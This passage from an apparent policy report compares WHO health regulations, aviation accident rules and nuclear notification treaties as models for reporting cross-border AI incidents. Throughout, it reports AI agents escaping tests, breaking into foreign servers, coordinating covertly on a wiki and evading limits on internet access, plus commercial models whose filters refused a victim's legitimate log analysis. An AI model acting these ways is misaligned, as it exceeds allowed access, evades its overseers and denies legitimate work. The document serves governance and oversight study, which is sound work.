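The Regulations do little to prevent these penalties. A country may go further than the WHO advises if it has a scientific basis and picks the least restrictive measure that works. If it refuses entry to travellers or goods, or delays them for more than 24 hours, it must explain its reasons to the WHO within 48 hours of imposing the measure. The WHO can ask it to reconsider but cannot make it do so. The 2024 amendments require the WHO to take account of supply chains and essential travel in its recommendations,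 but those recommendations are not binding.

George and Sadat think the WHO's all-or-nothing emergency declaration makes governments more likely to stay silent. National officials hesitate to report an event early because a declaration could do serious economic damage, and the WHO has been reluctant to make declarations for the same reason. George and Sadat recommend a scale with lower levels of alert. In 2024 states added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", but rejected a proposal for an early alert below the existing level.

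Under the disclosure condition for voluntary channels, trade and travel barriers are part of the harm from disclosing an outbreak, just as a ban on a developer's models would be part of the harm from disclosing an AI incident. A rule that forced governments to report but did not limit how others may react would leave that harm in place.

### The United States after its withdrawal

In July 2025 the United States formally rejected the 2024 amendments because it saw the Regulations as interference with national sovereignty. Ten other states rejected them, seven only because their parliaments needed time to approve the changes. China accepted the amendments in August 2025.

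President Trump had already ordered the United States to leave the WHO. Officials announced on 22 January 2026 that the withdrawal was complete, in *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), a statement on the website of the CDC, the American public health agency. They blamed the WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and its lack of independence from member states.

Whether the withdrawal followed the rules is disputed. According to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*, a departing member must give a year's notice and pay what it owes, and the United States had not paid. Lawrence Gostin, who co-wrote the article on the 2024 amendments, argues in 1News' *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization* (2026) that Trump needed Congress's approval because Congress had authorised American membership. The WHO responded that the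 notice raised issues for its board and assembly to consider later in 2026.

A country can leave the WHO without leaving the Regulations, as Phelan and Gostin also point out. Non-members can be parties, and the United States rejected only the new amendments, so it probably remains bound by the earlier text, including the duties to notify within 24 hours and to answer requests for verification. The main relevant difference is that under the earlier text the WHO "may", rather than "should", warn other countries if the United States refuses to cooperate. The United States could argue that rules made under the WHO's constitution no longer bind a country that has left the organisation, and there has been no ruling on the point.

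In practice, the loss of contact may matter more than the legal position. The United States has withdrawn its staff from the WHO, stopped funding it, and left the network through which countries share influenza data and virus samples. American officials intend to rely on agreements with individual countries instead, but 1News reports that they did not specify how many exist. Gostin doubts that the government will reach agreements with more than a couple of dozen countries, and thinks China is an unlikely partner.

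This is a discouraging precedent for any AI agreement that depends on American participation. Even while it was a committed member, the United States joined the 2005 Regulations with a reservation to protect its federal system. Where a duty to build up health surveillance fell to individual states, the federal government promised only to recommend it to them. A similar reservation to an AI agreement would matter a good deal, because the binding American duties to report AI incidents are in the laws of California and New York.

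### Applying the rules to AI incidents

Some of these rules would work for AI with little change. An international body would not need permission to accept reports from outside researchers, like those who found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki and in the RubyGems registry, and it could ask the US government to respond to them. It would need to protect sources better than the WHO does, because the Regulations allow the WHO to keep a source confidential only where this is "duly justified". An employee who reports a developer's incident risks losing their job and, in some countries, going to prison.

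A notification test that does not require harm would also help. Under a test modeled on the four questions, the Medicare breach would have been notifiable because it was unusual and crossed a border. California's law probably did not cover it.

The 24-hour deadline for verification is less useful. If the port authority in Country B told such a body about its crippled booking server, the body could require Country A to reply within a day. The deadline would add to the pressure of a diplomatic note, but Country A could still truthfully reply that it knew nothing. Health law tries to prevent this by requiring every government to build a system for detecting outbreaks. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a domestic law requiring developers to report incidents. Even in public health, where countries broadly agree on the need, George and Sadat found in 2021 that only a third had met these obligations.

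Another difficulty is that the Regulations oblige a government to report events on its own territory. This makes sense for disease because the patients and most of the evidence are in the same place. In the port case the damage and the logs are in different countries, so a rule copied word for word might put the duty to report on the country that was harmed. An AI rule would have to bind the developer's home state as well, wherever the harm occurred.

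An outbreak also hurts the country that hides it. Patients fill the hospitals, families talk, and doctors like Jiang Yanyong see that the official figures are wrong. But an AI agent that escapes from a test and breaks into a foreign server may harm nobody in its home state, where the only witnesses may be the developer's employees.

Outbreaks and AI incidents differ most in the evidence available to other countries. Once an infected traveller reached Thailand, scientists there could take a sample and study the virus without China's help. Because a virus carries its full genome, scientists can learn much of what a silent government knows from a few patients abroad. An AI agent leaves only traces on the server it breaks into, and the rest of the evidence normally stays with the developer. If anyone can download the model, a laboratory in Country B could test a copy, but it would still lack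 the logs.

In the Medicare case, a body with all the WHO's powers would have had no report to verify until OpenAI sent its email. In the port case, it could have warned other harbours within a day or two, using the port's own records. It would have needed the developer's evidence to learn why the agent acted as it did and whether the fault was still there, but the WHO has no right to demand equivalent evidence from a government that refuses to share it.

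## Air accidents: how investigation rights are divided between states

Aviation law gives foreign governments more access to evidence than health law does. After an air accident, several other states may send investigators to the scene, examine the wreckage and take part in reading the flight recorders. Any state with relevant information must supply it on request.

These rights come from the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* and its technical annexes. Governments signed the convention in Chicago in 1944, and it now has 193 parties. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, adopts the annexes. Under Article 3 of the convention, neither the convention nor its annexes apply to aircraft in military, customs or police service, much as the EU's AI Act excludes military AI.

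### Who tells whom, and who investigates

According to ICAO's *Accident Investigation*, Article 26 of the convention requires a member state to hold an inquiry when another member state's aircraft crashes in its territory, if anyone died or was seriously injured or if there was a serious technical defect. Annex 13 sets out the procedure. The current thirteenth edition, ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024), replaced all earlier ones on 28 November 2024.

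Suppose a Brazilian-made airliner, registered in Ireland and flown by a Kenyan airline, crashes in India. Under Annex 13, India is the state of occurrence, Ireland the state of registry, Kenya the state of the operator, and Brazil the state of design and of manufacture. India must notify the other three with as little delay as possible, even if some details are missing. India must also notify ICAO, unless the aircraft is very small.

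Conversely, if the aircraft nearly crashed over India and Indian officials have not noticed, Ireland or Kenya must tell India. This duty covers "serious incidents", which Annex 13 defines as those with a high probability of an accident.

A similar rule for AI would have obliged the US government to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, but only once American officials knew of it. In aviation, domestic law addresses that problem by requiring American aircraft operators to immediately report accidents and certain serious incidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the country's independent accident investigator.

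India leads the investigation because it has the wreckage, the witnesses and the air traffic recordings, and because no other state may send police or investigators onto its territory without permission. It can delegate the investigation, as Ukraine did in 2014 when it asked the Netherlands to investigate the destruction of Malaysia Airlines flight 17. If India neither investigates nor delegates, Annex 13 recommends that the other states involved ask it in writing to hand over the investigation. If 30 days pass without a reply, the state that asked should start investigating with whatever information it has.

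Ireland, Kenya and Brazil may each appoint an accredited representative, who can bring advisers, including engineers from the manufacturer. Representatives may visit the scene, examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, attend the reading of the flight recorders and receive copies of relevant documents. In return, they must share all the relevant information they have, and they may not reveal the investigation's progress without India's consent. A state whose only connection to the crash is that it lost citizens has fewer rights, but it may send an expert to visit the scene and see facts that India has cleared for release.

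The 1944 convention gave only the state of registry a place at the inquiry. The manufacturing state's role grew later because the people who had built an aircraft often understood it better than the investigators did. In 1962 ICAO's assembly urged governments to notify the state of manufacture promptly, especially after accidents to large modern aircraft, and called for a study of how that state's experts could help.

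Even a state with none of these roles must give the investigators any relevant information available to it if they ask, and it may then appoint its own representative. In the port case, a similar rule would apply to Country C, where the cloud company is, even though that country neither built the agent nor suffered the harm.

### Reports, records and blame

India must send a preliminary report to the other states involved within 30 days, but it does not have to publish it. ICAO's *Amendment to Annex 13 Update* (2024) explains that the annex does not require a state to publish anything until the final report is ready or, if it is not ready by then, the anniversary of the accident. India should publish the final report within twelve months if possible. If it does not, it must publish an interim statement on each anniversary until the report appears.

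The other states see the final report in draft and may comment. EU Monitor describes a proposal for the 2024 edition to shorten the comment period to 30 days, extendable to 60. India must then revise the report or, if the commenting state wants, attach the comments. If India publishes nothing for an unreasonable time, a participating state can ask it for permission to release its own statement about safety problems. According to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance*, a summary by the international pilots' federation IFALPA, if India does not answer within 30 days, the state should release the statement after coordinating with the other participants. India could still block the statement by refusing within the 30 days.

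The only purpose of the investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Police and courts may conduct their own separate inquiries. Annex 13 also protects cockpit recordings, witness statements and similar records. A state may release them for another purpose only if a competent authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely damage to this investigation and future ones. This gives pilots and engineers some reason to speak openly, although it does not give them immunity.

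### The duty to warn operators of the same design

Annex 8, on airworthiness, covers the other aircraft of the same type. The state of design must send safety information to every state that has reported having such an aircraft on its register, and to any other member state that asks. This information is usually an airworthiness directive, which orders an inspection, a repair or a change in procedure. States of registry must ensure that reports of faults reach the company responsible for the design.

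The duty covers generally applicable information that the state of design "has found necessary" for safe operation, so it depends on that state's own judgement. It also depends on knowing who should receive the information. Brazil knows which governments have its airliners on their registers, but nobody keeps a comparable list for an AI model that anyone can download. A list matters less for a model that runs only on the developer's own servers, because the developer can repair every copy at once.

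### Opting out in public

ICAO issues binding standards and advisory recommended practices. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, counts about 12,000 of them across nineteen annexes. But Article 38 of the convention lets a state depart from a standard if it immediately notifies ICAO of the difference, and ICAO then informs the other members. When ICAO amends a standard, a state that will not change its own rules to match has 60 days to give notice.

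The United States, for example, has filed a difference about the protection of investigation records, because American law requires public disclosure of accident facts and American courts can order the release of recordings. Such filings are routine. Under the European Union's procedure for agreeing on them, the Commission must propose a common position at least two months before ICAO's deadline (European Union, 2026).

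Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), an essay by the lawyer Jianyun Huang, credits this openness, rather than sanctions, with the nearly universal adoption of ICAO's standards, and proposes an international AI organisation that would borrow from it. Openness surely helps, but the essay overstates its effect. ICAO also audits its members, and the United States restricts flights by airlines from countries whose safety oversight it considers inadequate. Airlines need access to foreign airports, so governments have strong commercial reasons to comply.

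An AI agreement could still use a version of Article 38. If Country A had declared in advance that it would not share logs related to national security, Country B would know before an incident that it needed another source. The risk is that every home state would file a difference on the information-sharing clause, which is the most important one.

### Which state is which in an AI incident

| Aviation role | Nearest AI equivalent | Main evidence after an air accident | Main evidence after an AI incident |
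|---|---|---|---|
| State of occurrence | Affected state | Wreckage, flight recorders, witnesses | Its own server logs and the damage |
| State of design | Home state | Design and test data, held by the manufacturer | Activity logs, reasoning traces and the model itself, held by the developer |
| State of the operator | State of the company running the agent | Maintenance and training records | That company's logs; for an agent in testing, this is usually the home state again |
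| State of registry | None | Registration and airworthiness records | None, because states do not register agents |

After an air crash, the state of occurrence and the state of design have reason to cooperate because each needs the other. India has the recorders, and Brazil has the engineers who can interpret them. In the port case, the dependence would be almost entirely one-sided.

If AI investigations followed Annex 13, Country B would therefore lead an inquiry into evidence that was mostly abroad. The inquiry would depend almost entirely on the duty of any state to supply relevant information on request, which is only a supporting rule in aviation. Annex 13 sets no penalty for a state that ignores this duty, and the duty covers only information "available to" the state. The NTSB can subpoena documents from Boeing, but no US agency has an equivalent role for AI developers.

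Giving the lead to the home state would put the investigators close to the logs, but they might be investigating a national champion or their own government's contractor. It would probably be better to leave Country B in charge and let its representative be present when engineers in Country A extract the logs. Air accident investigators already do this with flight recorders, which they often take to a laboratory in another country.

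Remotely piloted aircraft are the closest aviation parallel to cross-border AI incidents, since the pilot's controls may be far from the crash. ICAO planned amendments, due to apply from 26 November 2026, to clarify which parts of these systems investigators should have access to.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor reading had led a flight-control program called MCAS, which Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual, to push the nose down repeatedly.

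The formal system worked quickly at first. Indonesia led the investigation, and the NTSB took part with advisers from Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive on how crews should respond if the nose kept dropping, but it did not name MCAS.

In early December 2018, FAA staff estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody corrected the design. The estimate assumed that 99 crews in 100 would cope with the fault. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed, killing another 157 people. The public learned of the estimate only in December 2019, from a committee of the US House of Representatives.

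Nothing published so far suggests that the FAA gave the estimate to foreign regulators before the second crash, and Annex 8 did not clearly require it to. The FAA had sent out the instruction it considered necessary, so it could follow the rule without disclosing how dangerous it thought the aircraft was. In AI, a home state might similarly tell other governments to install an update without mentioning that its experts expected further break-ins. A duty to pass on safety instructions should also cover the risk assessments behind them.

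After the second crash, other countries did not wait for the FAA.

| Date in March 2019 | What regulators did |
|---|---|
| 11 | China grounds the aircraft, and Indonesia follows. The FAA tells other regulators that it still considers the MAX airworthy |
| 12 | Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom and the EU's aviation agency suspend flights. The FAA sees no basis for a grounding and adds that no other authority has given it data that would justify one |
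| 13 | Canada closes its airspace to the MAX, citing satellite tracking data. The United States grounds it a few hours later |

The state with the most information about the design acted last. The others had little more evidence than two similar crashes of a new aircraft within five months, but that was reason enough to be cautious. Each of them could close its own airspace to the aircraft without anyone's consent. Governments have a comparable power over AI products on their markets, but Australia could not have used it to block the agent that entered the Medicare portal, because OpenAI had never offered that agent in Australia.

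The crash also damaged foreign trust in the FAA. Ethiopia sent flight 302's recorders to France rather than the United States. The EU's agency had largely relied on the FAA's approval of the MAX. After the crash, it carried out its own review and cleared the aircraft in January 2021, two months after the FAA did. If a home state withholds a warning, other governments may stop accepting its assurances, a risk that officials can easily overlook when they decide to stay silent.

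### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

Annex 13 worked less well when the state in charge of the investigation had caused the crash. On 8 January 2020, Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iranian officials first blamed a technical fault. They admitted the shootdown on 11 January, after videos of a missile strike had appeared online and Canada's prime minister had cited intelligence that pointed to one.

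As the state of occurrence, Iran led the investigation and controlled the recorders. It lacked the equipment to read them, but did not let French investigators read them in Paris until July, more than six months after the crash. Canada lost 55 citizens, but it was not the state of registry, operator, design or manufacture, so it had only the limited rights of a state with victims. Iran's final report, in March 2021, concluded that an air defence operator had misaligned his equipment and mistaken the airliner for a threat. Canada's Transportation Safety Board objected that the report offered little evidence for this and did not explain why Iran had left its airspace open to civil aircraft that night.

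An Ontario court found in 2021 that the shooting was a deliberate act of terrorism and awarded C$107 million to the families of six victims. Iran did not defend the case. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom sued Iran at the International Court of Justice in July 2023 under a 1971 treaty against attacks on civil aviation. They also brought a claim before ICAO's council in January 2024. The council decided in March 2025 that it could hear the claim, and Iran appealed to the International Court of Justice the following month.

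The four states could bring these cases because aviation treaties give the court or the council jurisdiction over certain disputes. But the council took more than a year just to decide that it had jurisdiction.

Iran had caused the loss of flight 752 and also held the evidence. The early facts came from videos and foreign intelligence rather than from the investigation. After an AI incident, the developer's home state would be in Iran's position if the agent had been working for its armed forces or intelligence services.

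### China Eastern flight 5735

On 21 March 2022 a Boeing 737-800 of China Eastern Airlines dived into a hillside in southern China, killing all 132 people on board. China was the state of occurrence, registry and operator, so the United States, as the state of design and manufacture, was the main outside participant. The NTSB sent representatives and helped Chinese investigators download the cockpit voice recorder at its laboratory in Washington.

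China completed a preliminary report within the 30 days and published a summary, which mentioned no fault in the aircraft. In May 2022 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that American officials believed someone in the cockpit had put the aircraft into the dive. China's aviation regulator released short statements on the first two anniversaries without giving a cause, and apparently released none on the third. In 2025 it reportedly refused a request for information, saying disclosure could endanger national security and social stability. After the fourth anniversary, *ICAO Rewrites the Crash Investigation Rulebook*, an article by the aviation company MiGFlug, still listed the final report as withheld.

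The United States therefore knew far more than the public, but Annex 13 forbids participants to disclose an investigation's findings without the consent of the state in charge. This arrangement protects a small group of states, while everyone else has to wait for the findings. Airlines elsewhere could take some reassurance from knowing that US regulators, who had access to the evidence, ordered no emergency change to the 737-800. But the airlines could not learn what, if anything, to change in how they select and support pilots.

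An investigation of this kind would still be a great improvement for Country B if it took part, because its engineers need the facts more than the public does. A third country whose port ran the same booking software would be no better off than before.

### ICAO's answer to conflicts of interest

On 27 March 2026 ICAO's council amended Annex 13 so that conflicts of interest do not leave investigations "halted or compromised" (ICAO, 2026). Aviation News Online's *ICAO tightens accident investigation rules to boost transparency and independence* links the change to recent cases in which states delayed investigations, cut them short or never completed a final report. The new provisions apply from 23 November 2028. According to Thormodsson's *Update from ICAO Accident Investigation Section*, they encourage a state with a conflict of interest to delegate the investigation to another state or a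 regional body, or to invite outside observers.

Thormodsson presents these as measures that states "may" take. Iran would probably not have taken them in 2020, and a state that dislikes any binding part of the amendment can still file a difference. The amendment will help most where a government wants outsiders to believe its findings. A government could want the same after an AI incident. If Country A's investigators concluded that an intrusion was an accident, a foreign observer who had seen the logs would make the conclusion much more convincing.

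### Should AI borrow no-blame investigation?

The legal scholar Michael Chatzipanagiotis has proposed using principles from aviation to improve the EU AI Act's incident rules. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises the two main ideas as separating reporting from liability and giving investigations to independent authorities. Ansari agrees that operators, regulators and investigators should be different bodies, because otherwise operators tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them.

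The AI Act currently does neither. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that AI providers investigate their own incidents, and that providers of AI systems have no specific duty to report what they find. The AI Office both receives reports and imposes fines, and Australia's plan has a similar tension. Having one body investigate and another punish would ease the problem in both places.

Similar proposals exist in the United States. The think tank CSET has recommended an independent agency to look for the root causes of significant AI incidents. The Aspen Policy Academy, a training programme, has drafted an investigation procedure for the state of Utah, according to StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*. Such an agency would also help other countries, because Country B's representative would have a counterpart in Country A with access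 to the developer.

Aviation also gets information from workers, not only from companies. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary reporting programmes at the FAA, for groups such as pilots, flight attendants, technicians and air traffic controllers. A similar channel for AI developers' employees would be worth having even without a new agency.

Nobody yet knows how to investigate AI incidents as reliably as air crashes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls the analysis of such incidents "nascent". Airliners carry recorders that must store a prescribed list of measurements, while each AI developer decides largely for itself what to log. This is a reason to start modestly, but it doesn't justify leaving the work to developers, since air investigators also developed their methods by investigating crashes.

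The number of incidents is a harder problem. Ansari doubts that any existing system fits AI exactly, and compares the everyday use of models to financial transactions, which are small, numerous and spread across many companies. Airliners crash rarely enough for each accident to get its own investigation team, but OpenAI alone had notified more than 100 organisations of AI incidents by October 2026. Investigating every incident internationally would be impossible, so governments would have to reserve international investigations for the worst cases and the near misses that could have been as bad, and handle the rest with short notices.

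Separating reports from liability could also hurt victims. Under a 1999 treaty, an airline must normally compensate the family of a passenger who dies on an international flight, up to a fixed sum, without proof of fault, so the family does not need the investigators' files. The port authority in Country B has no such guarantee. If the developer's logs were available only to a no-blame investigation, the authority might be unable to prove its claim. There is therefore a case for copying aviation's compensation rules along with its protection of records.

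The most serious obstacle is that investigation rights would not be reciprocal in AI, as they are in aviation. The United States accepts questions from Indian investigators about a Boeing partly because Americans fly in aircraft made in Europe, Canada and Brazil, and American investigators want the same access when one of those crashes. Almost every country could be the state of occurrence one year and the state of registry or operator the next. In AI, Country B would nearly always be asking the questions, with the United States and China answering them.

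## Detecting an incident from outside

When a home state won't share its records, an affected state can still look for its own evidence. This works best for nuclear accidents, because radioactive material drifts across borders and any neighbour with the right instruments can measure it.

### Chernobyl and the treaty that followed

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant about 1,100 kilometres away. Its managers first suspected a leak at their own plant, but other Swedish stations were recording the same rise in radiation, and the wind had been blowing from the south-east. Moscow admitted the accident that evening, after Swedish diplomats pressed for an answer. The Option Space, a newsletter that covers AI governance, notes that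 the Soviet government did not disclose the full extent of the damage until 25 August.

The Soviet Union acknowledged the Chernobyl accident within a day of Swedish instruments detecting its fallout, but other countries could not tell from the readings why the reactor had exploded. They needed Soviet records for that, and waited four months to get them.

No treaty had required the Soviet Union to warn anyone. On 26 September 1986 governments adopted the Early Notification Convention, which has 136 parties (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*). A party must give notice when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border in amounts that matter for another state's safety (full text in Centre for International Law, *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*,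 1986). The duty covers accidents at the party's own facilities and at those of private companies under its jurisdiction.

The party must tell the states at risk "forthwith" what kind of accident has happened, when and where. It must then promptly send whatever information it has on the cause, the quantity and composition of the release, the weather, its radiation measurements and the protective steps it has taken. Recipients may use these details freely unless the sender gives them in confidence. Under originator control, they would need the sender's permission to pass anything on. Each party must also keep a contact point open at all hours.

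The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident relies heavily on the state where the accident happened, which makes the first judgement about whether a release matters abroad and need only send data it already has. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) forwards notices but, unlike the WHO, has no power under its convention to demand an answer about a rumour. One clause helps states detect accidents themselves. If a country without nuclear activities borders a nuclear state that has not joined, the IAEA must, on request, look into setting up a radiation monitoring system for the country without them.

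Nuclear weapons are not on the convention's list of covered facilities and activities. For accidents outside the list, Article 3 provides only that parties "may notify". The five recognised nuclear-weapon states declared that they would report weapons accidents voluntarily, so each government decides whether to report the accidents it most wants to hide.

### Ruthenium-106 and Nyonoksa

In early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope that comes from spent nuclear fuel, but nobody had reported an accident. Olivier Masson and colleagues (2019) later combined more than 1,300 measurements and traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak reprocessing plant is located. They also inferred from the chemistry that the material was about two years old and had escaped at a late stage of reprocessing. Russia's state nuclear company,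 Rosatom, denied any release, and a Russian commission suggested that the ruthenium might have come from a satellite that burned up in the atmosphere.

The outsiders had therefore worked out the region, the approximate date and the likely industrial process without help from Russia, but Russia never admitted to the release. It may not have broken the convention. The concentrations in the rest of Europe were harmless, so Russia could argue that the release had no safety significance for another state.

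On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed five Rosatom employees. Russian officials described a test of a rocket engine with an "isotope power source". American officials said a nuclear reaction had occurred while a Russian team was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident covers any nuclear reactor "wherever located" but not isotope power sources in weapons, so it did not require Russia to report the accident as Russian officials described it.

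Within days of the explosion, two Russian stations in the global network that monitors for nuclear tests stopped sending data, and two more followed. The treaty behind the network is not in force, and a Russian deputy foreign minister said that sharing the data was voluntary. Instruments in Norway still registered the explosion. A detector inside the home state works only while that state allows it, and several sources of evidence about AI have the same weakness.

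### The victim's own logs

An AI agent that breaks into a foreign server leaves no physical trace, like a radioactive isotope, that would identify its source. Even a victim with excellent logs may not learn whose agent it was.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company reconstructed the July intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events. Within hours it could list the credentials the agents had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. It could not identify the model, or even tell whether it was a commercial model or one that anybody can download. It reported the break-in to the police, and learned who was responsible only when OpenAI came forward, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

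Country A cannot stop a port authority in Country B from reading the authority's own logs, so those logs are Country B's most dependable evidence. But AI developers can unintentionally obstruct the analysis. When Hugging Face tried to analyse its logs with leading commercial models, their safety filters rejected the attack commands in the data, and it had to run a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines instead. A victim that relied on commercial models could have its investigation blocked by the same company whose agent had broken in.

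At least two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed the intrusion, according to the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). One intrusion exposed several hundred rows of a real company's data.

### Cloud companies and network operators

About 98.5% of the agents' edits to the German wiki came from addresses in Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. OpenAI rents computers there, as do many other customers. An outsider can identify the cloud company from the address, but only that company can match the address and time to an account. This would help considerably with attribution, though the company still could not explain why the agent acted as it did.

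Network operators can see which addresses exchanged data, when and how much, but encryption usually hides the content. Their records could confirm that a burst of traffic reached the port from a particular data centre at 3 am.

The customer's contract, privacy law and the cloud company's own government can all block this route. Under an agreement with the United States, Australian police investigating serious crimes can send orders for data directly to American providers. But the agreement does not allow Australia to target American persons, including companies incorporated in the United States, so Australia could not have used it to get data from OpenAI's account. It would have had to use the ordinary legal assistance procedure, which goes through the US government and often takes many months.

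### Outside researchers

Four researchers published the report that attributed 14,666 edits on the German wiki to 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color. They could do this because the agents had written in public and identified themselves as OpenAI's. Within hours, a German researcher had given the data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that he and other volunteers soon listed at least 14 websites with likely agent activity, including a wiki for a school chemistry class. They had not traced the activity on most of the new sites to any company.

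In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), who work mainly at or with the non-profit AI research lab Transluce, studied about 30,000 requests to a web security service that agents had apparently used to get round limits on their internet access. A victim's logs might show only the service's address, but the service published records of its scans. The researchers found signs of agent activity dating from March 2026, two months before the earliest incident then known, and weaker signs from November 2025. They also found three attempts to hack public data providers, all apparently unsuccessful. They linked two of these to the agents from the German wiki by their shared targets, tactics and timing, and cautioned that private scans could hide attempts that had succeeded.

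A week later the same team found that agents had sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website on 17 June, including one crude hacking attempt. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag that began with "oai". On 25 September, 100 days after the requests, the team alerted the department, which replied that it had observed no impact. The tactics matched in a similar case at Library and Archives Canada, but the researchers did not confidently attribute that activity to OpenAI.

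These attributions are persuasive but circumstantial. Anyone can put "oai" in a web request, and a rival or foreign agency that wanted to embarrass OpenAI could imitate its agents' habits now that researchers have published them, so the developer's confirmation still matters a good deal. OpenAI has acknowledged some of what Transluce found, according to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*.

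A home state would find it hard to silence volunteers in several countries, but website owners can delete pages. Public traces may also become rarer, since the researchers found so much because the agents were careless, and developers are now trying to keep the agents off the open internet.

### Incident databases

Databases collect incidents that somebody has already made public. The entry about the German wiki in the volunteer-built AI Incident Database, *Incident 1668*, refers readers to the researchers' report for the evidence. It also mentions that a moderator had been deleting the agents' pages, so the moderator had evidently seen the activity before the report appeared.

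The OECD's incident monitor, whose summaries are AI-generated, has at least two entries on the wiki. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) puts the events in spring 2024, two years too early. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines the wiki with the attack on Hugging Face. An official in Country B who counted entries would overcount incidents, and might mistake several entries based on one investigation for independent confirmation.

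A database can still help Country B recognise a pattern, such as the same unexplained traffic at other ports. But it cannot support an attribution beyond what its sources established, and a developer or government can keep an incident out of the database by not publishing it.

### Whistleblowers

An employee can reveal, as no outside instrument can, that an incident happened inside the company, that managers knew about it, or that the government told them to keep quiet. An employee is probably the only source available to Country B that could directly show whether Country A's government doesn't know about the incident, knows but hasn't shared it, or is enforcing a ban on disclosure.

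The EU's AI Office has a secure inbox where people who work with a developer of general-purpose models can send reports in any EU language and answer follow-up questions without giving their names, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*. The Office's two other channels, for general complaints and for companies that build on someone else's model, are not anonymous. The general one also excludes breaches of the duties on developers of general-purpose models, so a member of the public could not use it to complain that OpenAI had failed to report an incident.

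Anonymity protects an employee less when only six engineers knew about the incident. The EU can do little for an employee in San Francisco who is fired for reporting one. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it does not cover reports to foreign regulators. If the home state has classified the incident, it can also prosecute the employee.

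OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during a collaboration with outsiders. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified but expects them to discourage others. A whistleblower with documents would give Country B excellent evidence for attributing an incident. Without documents, Country B would have a good question to put to the developer but could prove little.

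### Evaluators inside the developers

Since October 2026, a few outside evaluators have worked inside the companies, where they can see activity logs, training data and unreleased models. This is the closest equivalent to on-site monitoring at a nuclear reactor. The terms of their access vary greatly. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) and CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describe Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The main accounts of OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo Research, another evaluator, are thezvi's, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

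| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people with company computers and office space | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Internal chat; anything OpenAI withholds on technical, security or intellectual property grounds |
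| Talking to staff | Staff may share information much as they would with a colleague | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Publishing | No company veto; narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so, and a published refusal would show other governments where to direct their questions.

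OpenAI has signed agreements with three more assessors: METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run, and Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment tests. According to thezvi, Transluce won't be able to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Medicare agent ran on such a model, and Transluce was among the first to publish traces of the agents' activity in Australia. In September, OpenAI's chief executive promised assessors "employee-like access", but none of the four has it. OpenAI says that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

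External evaluators' right to publish has nevertheless improved. In a pilot at OpenAI over the summer, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research gave the company a 61-page report and published only a broad summary. They could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

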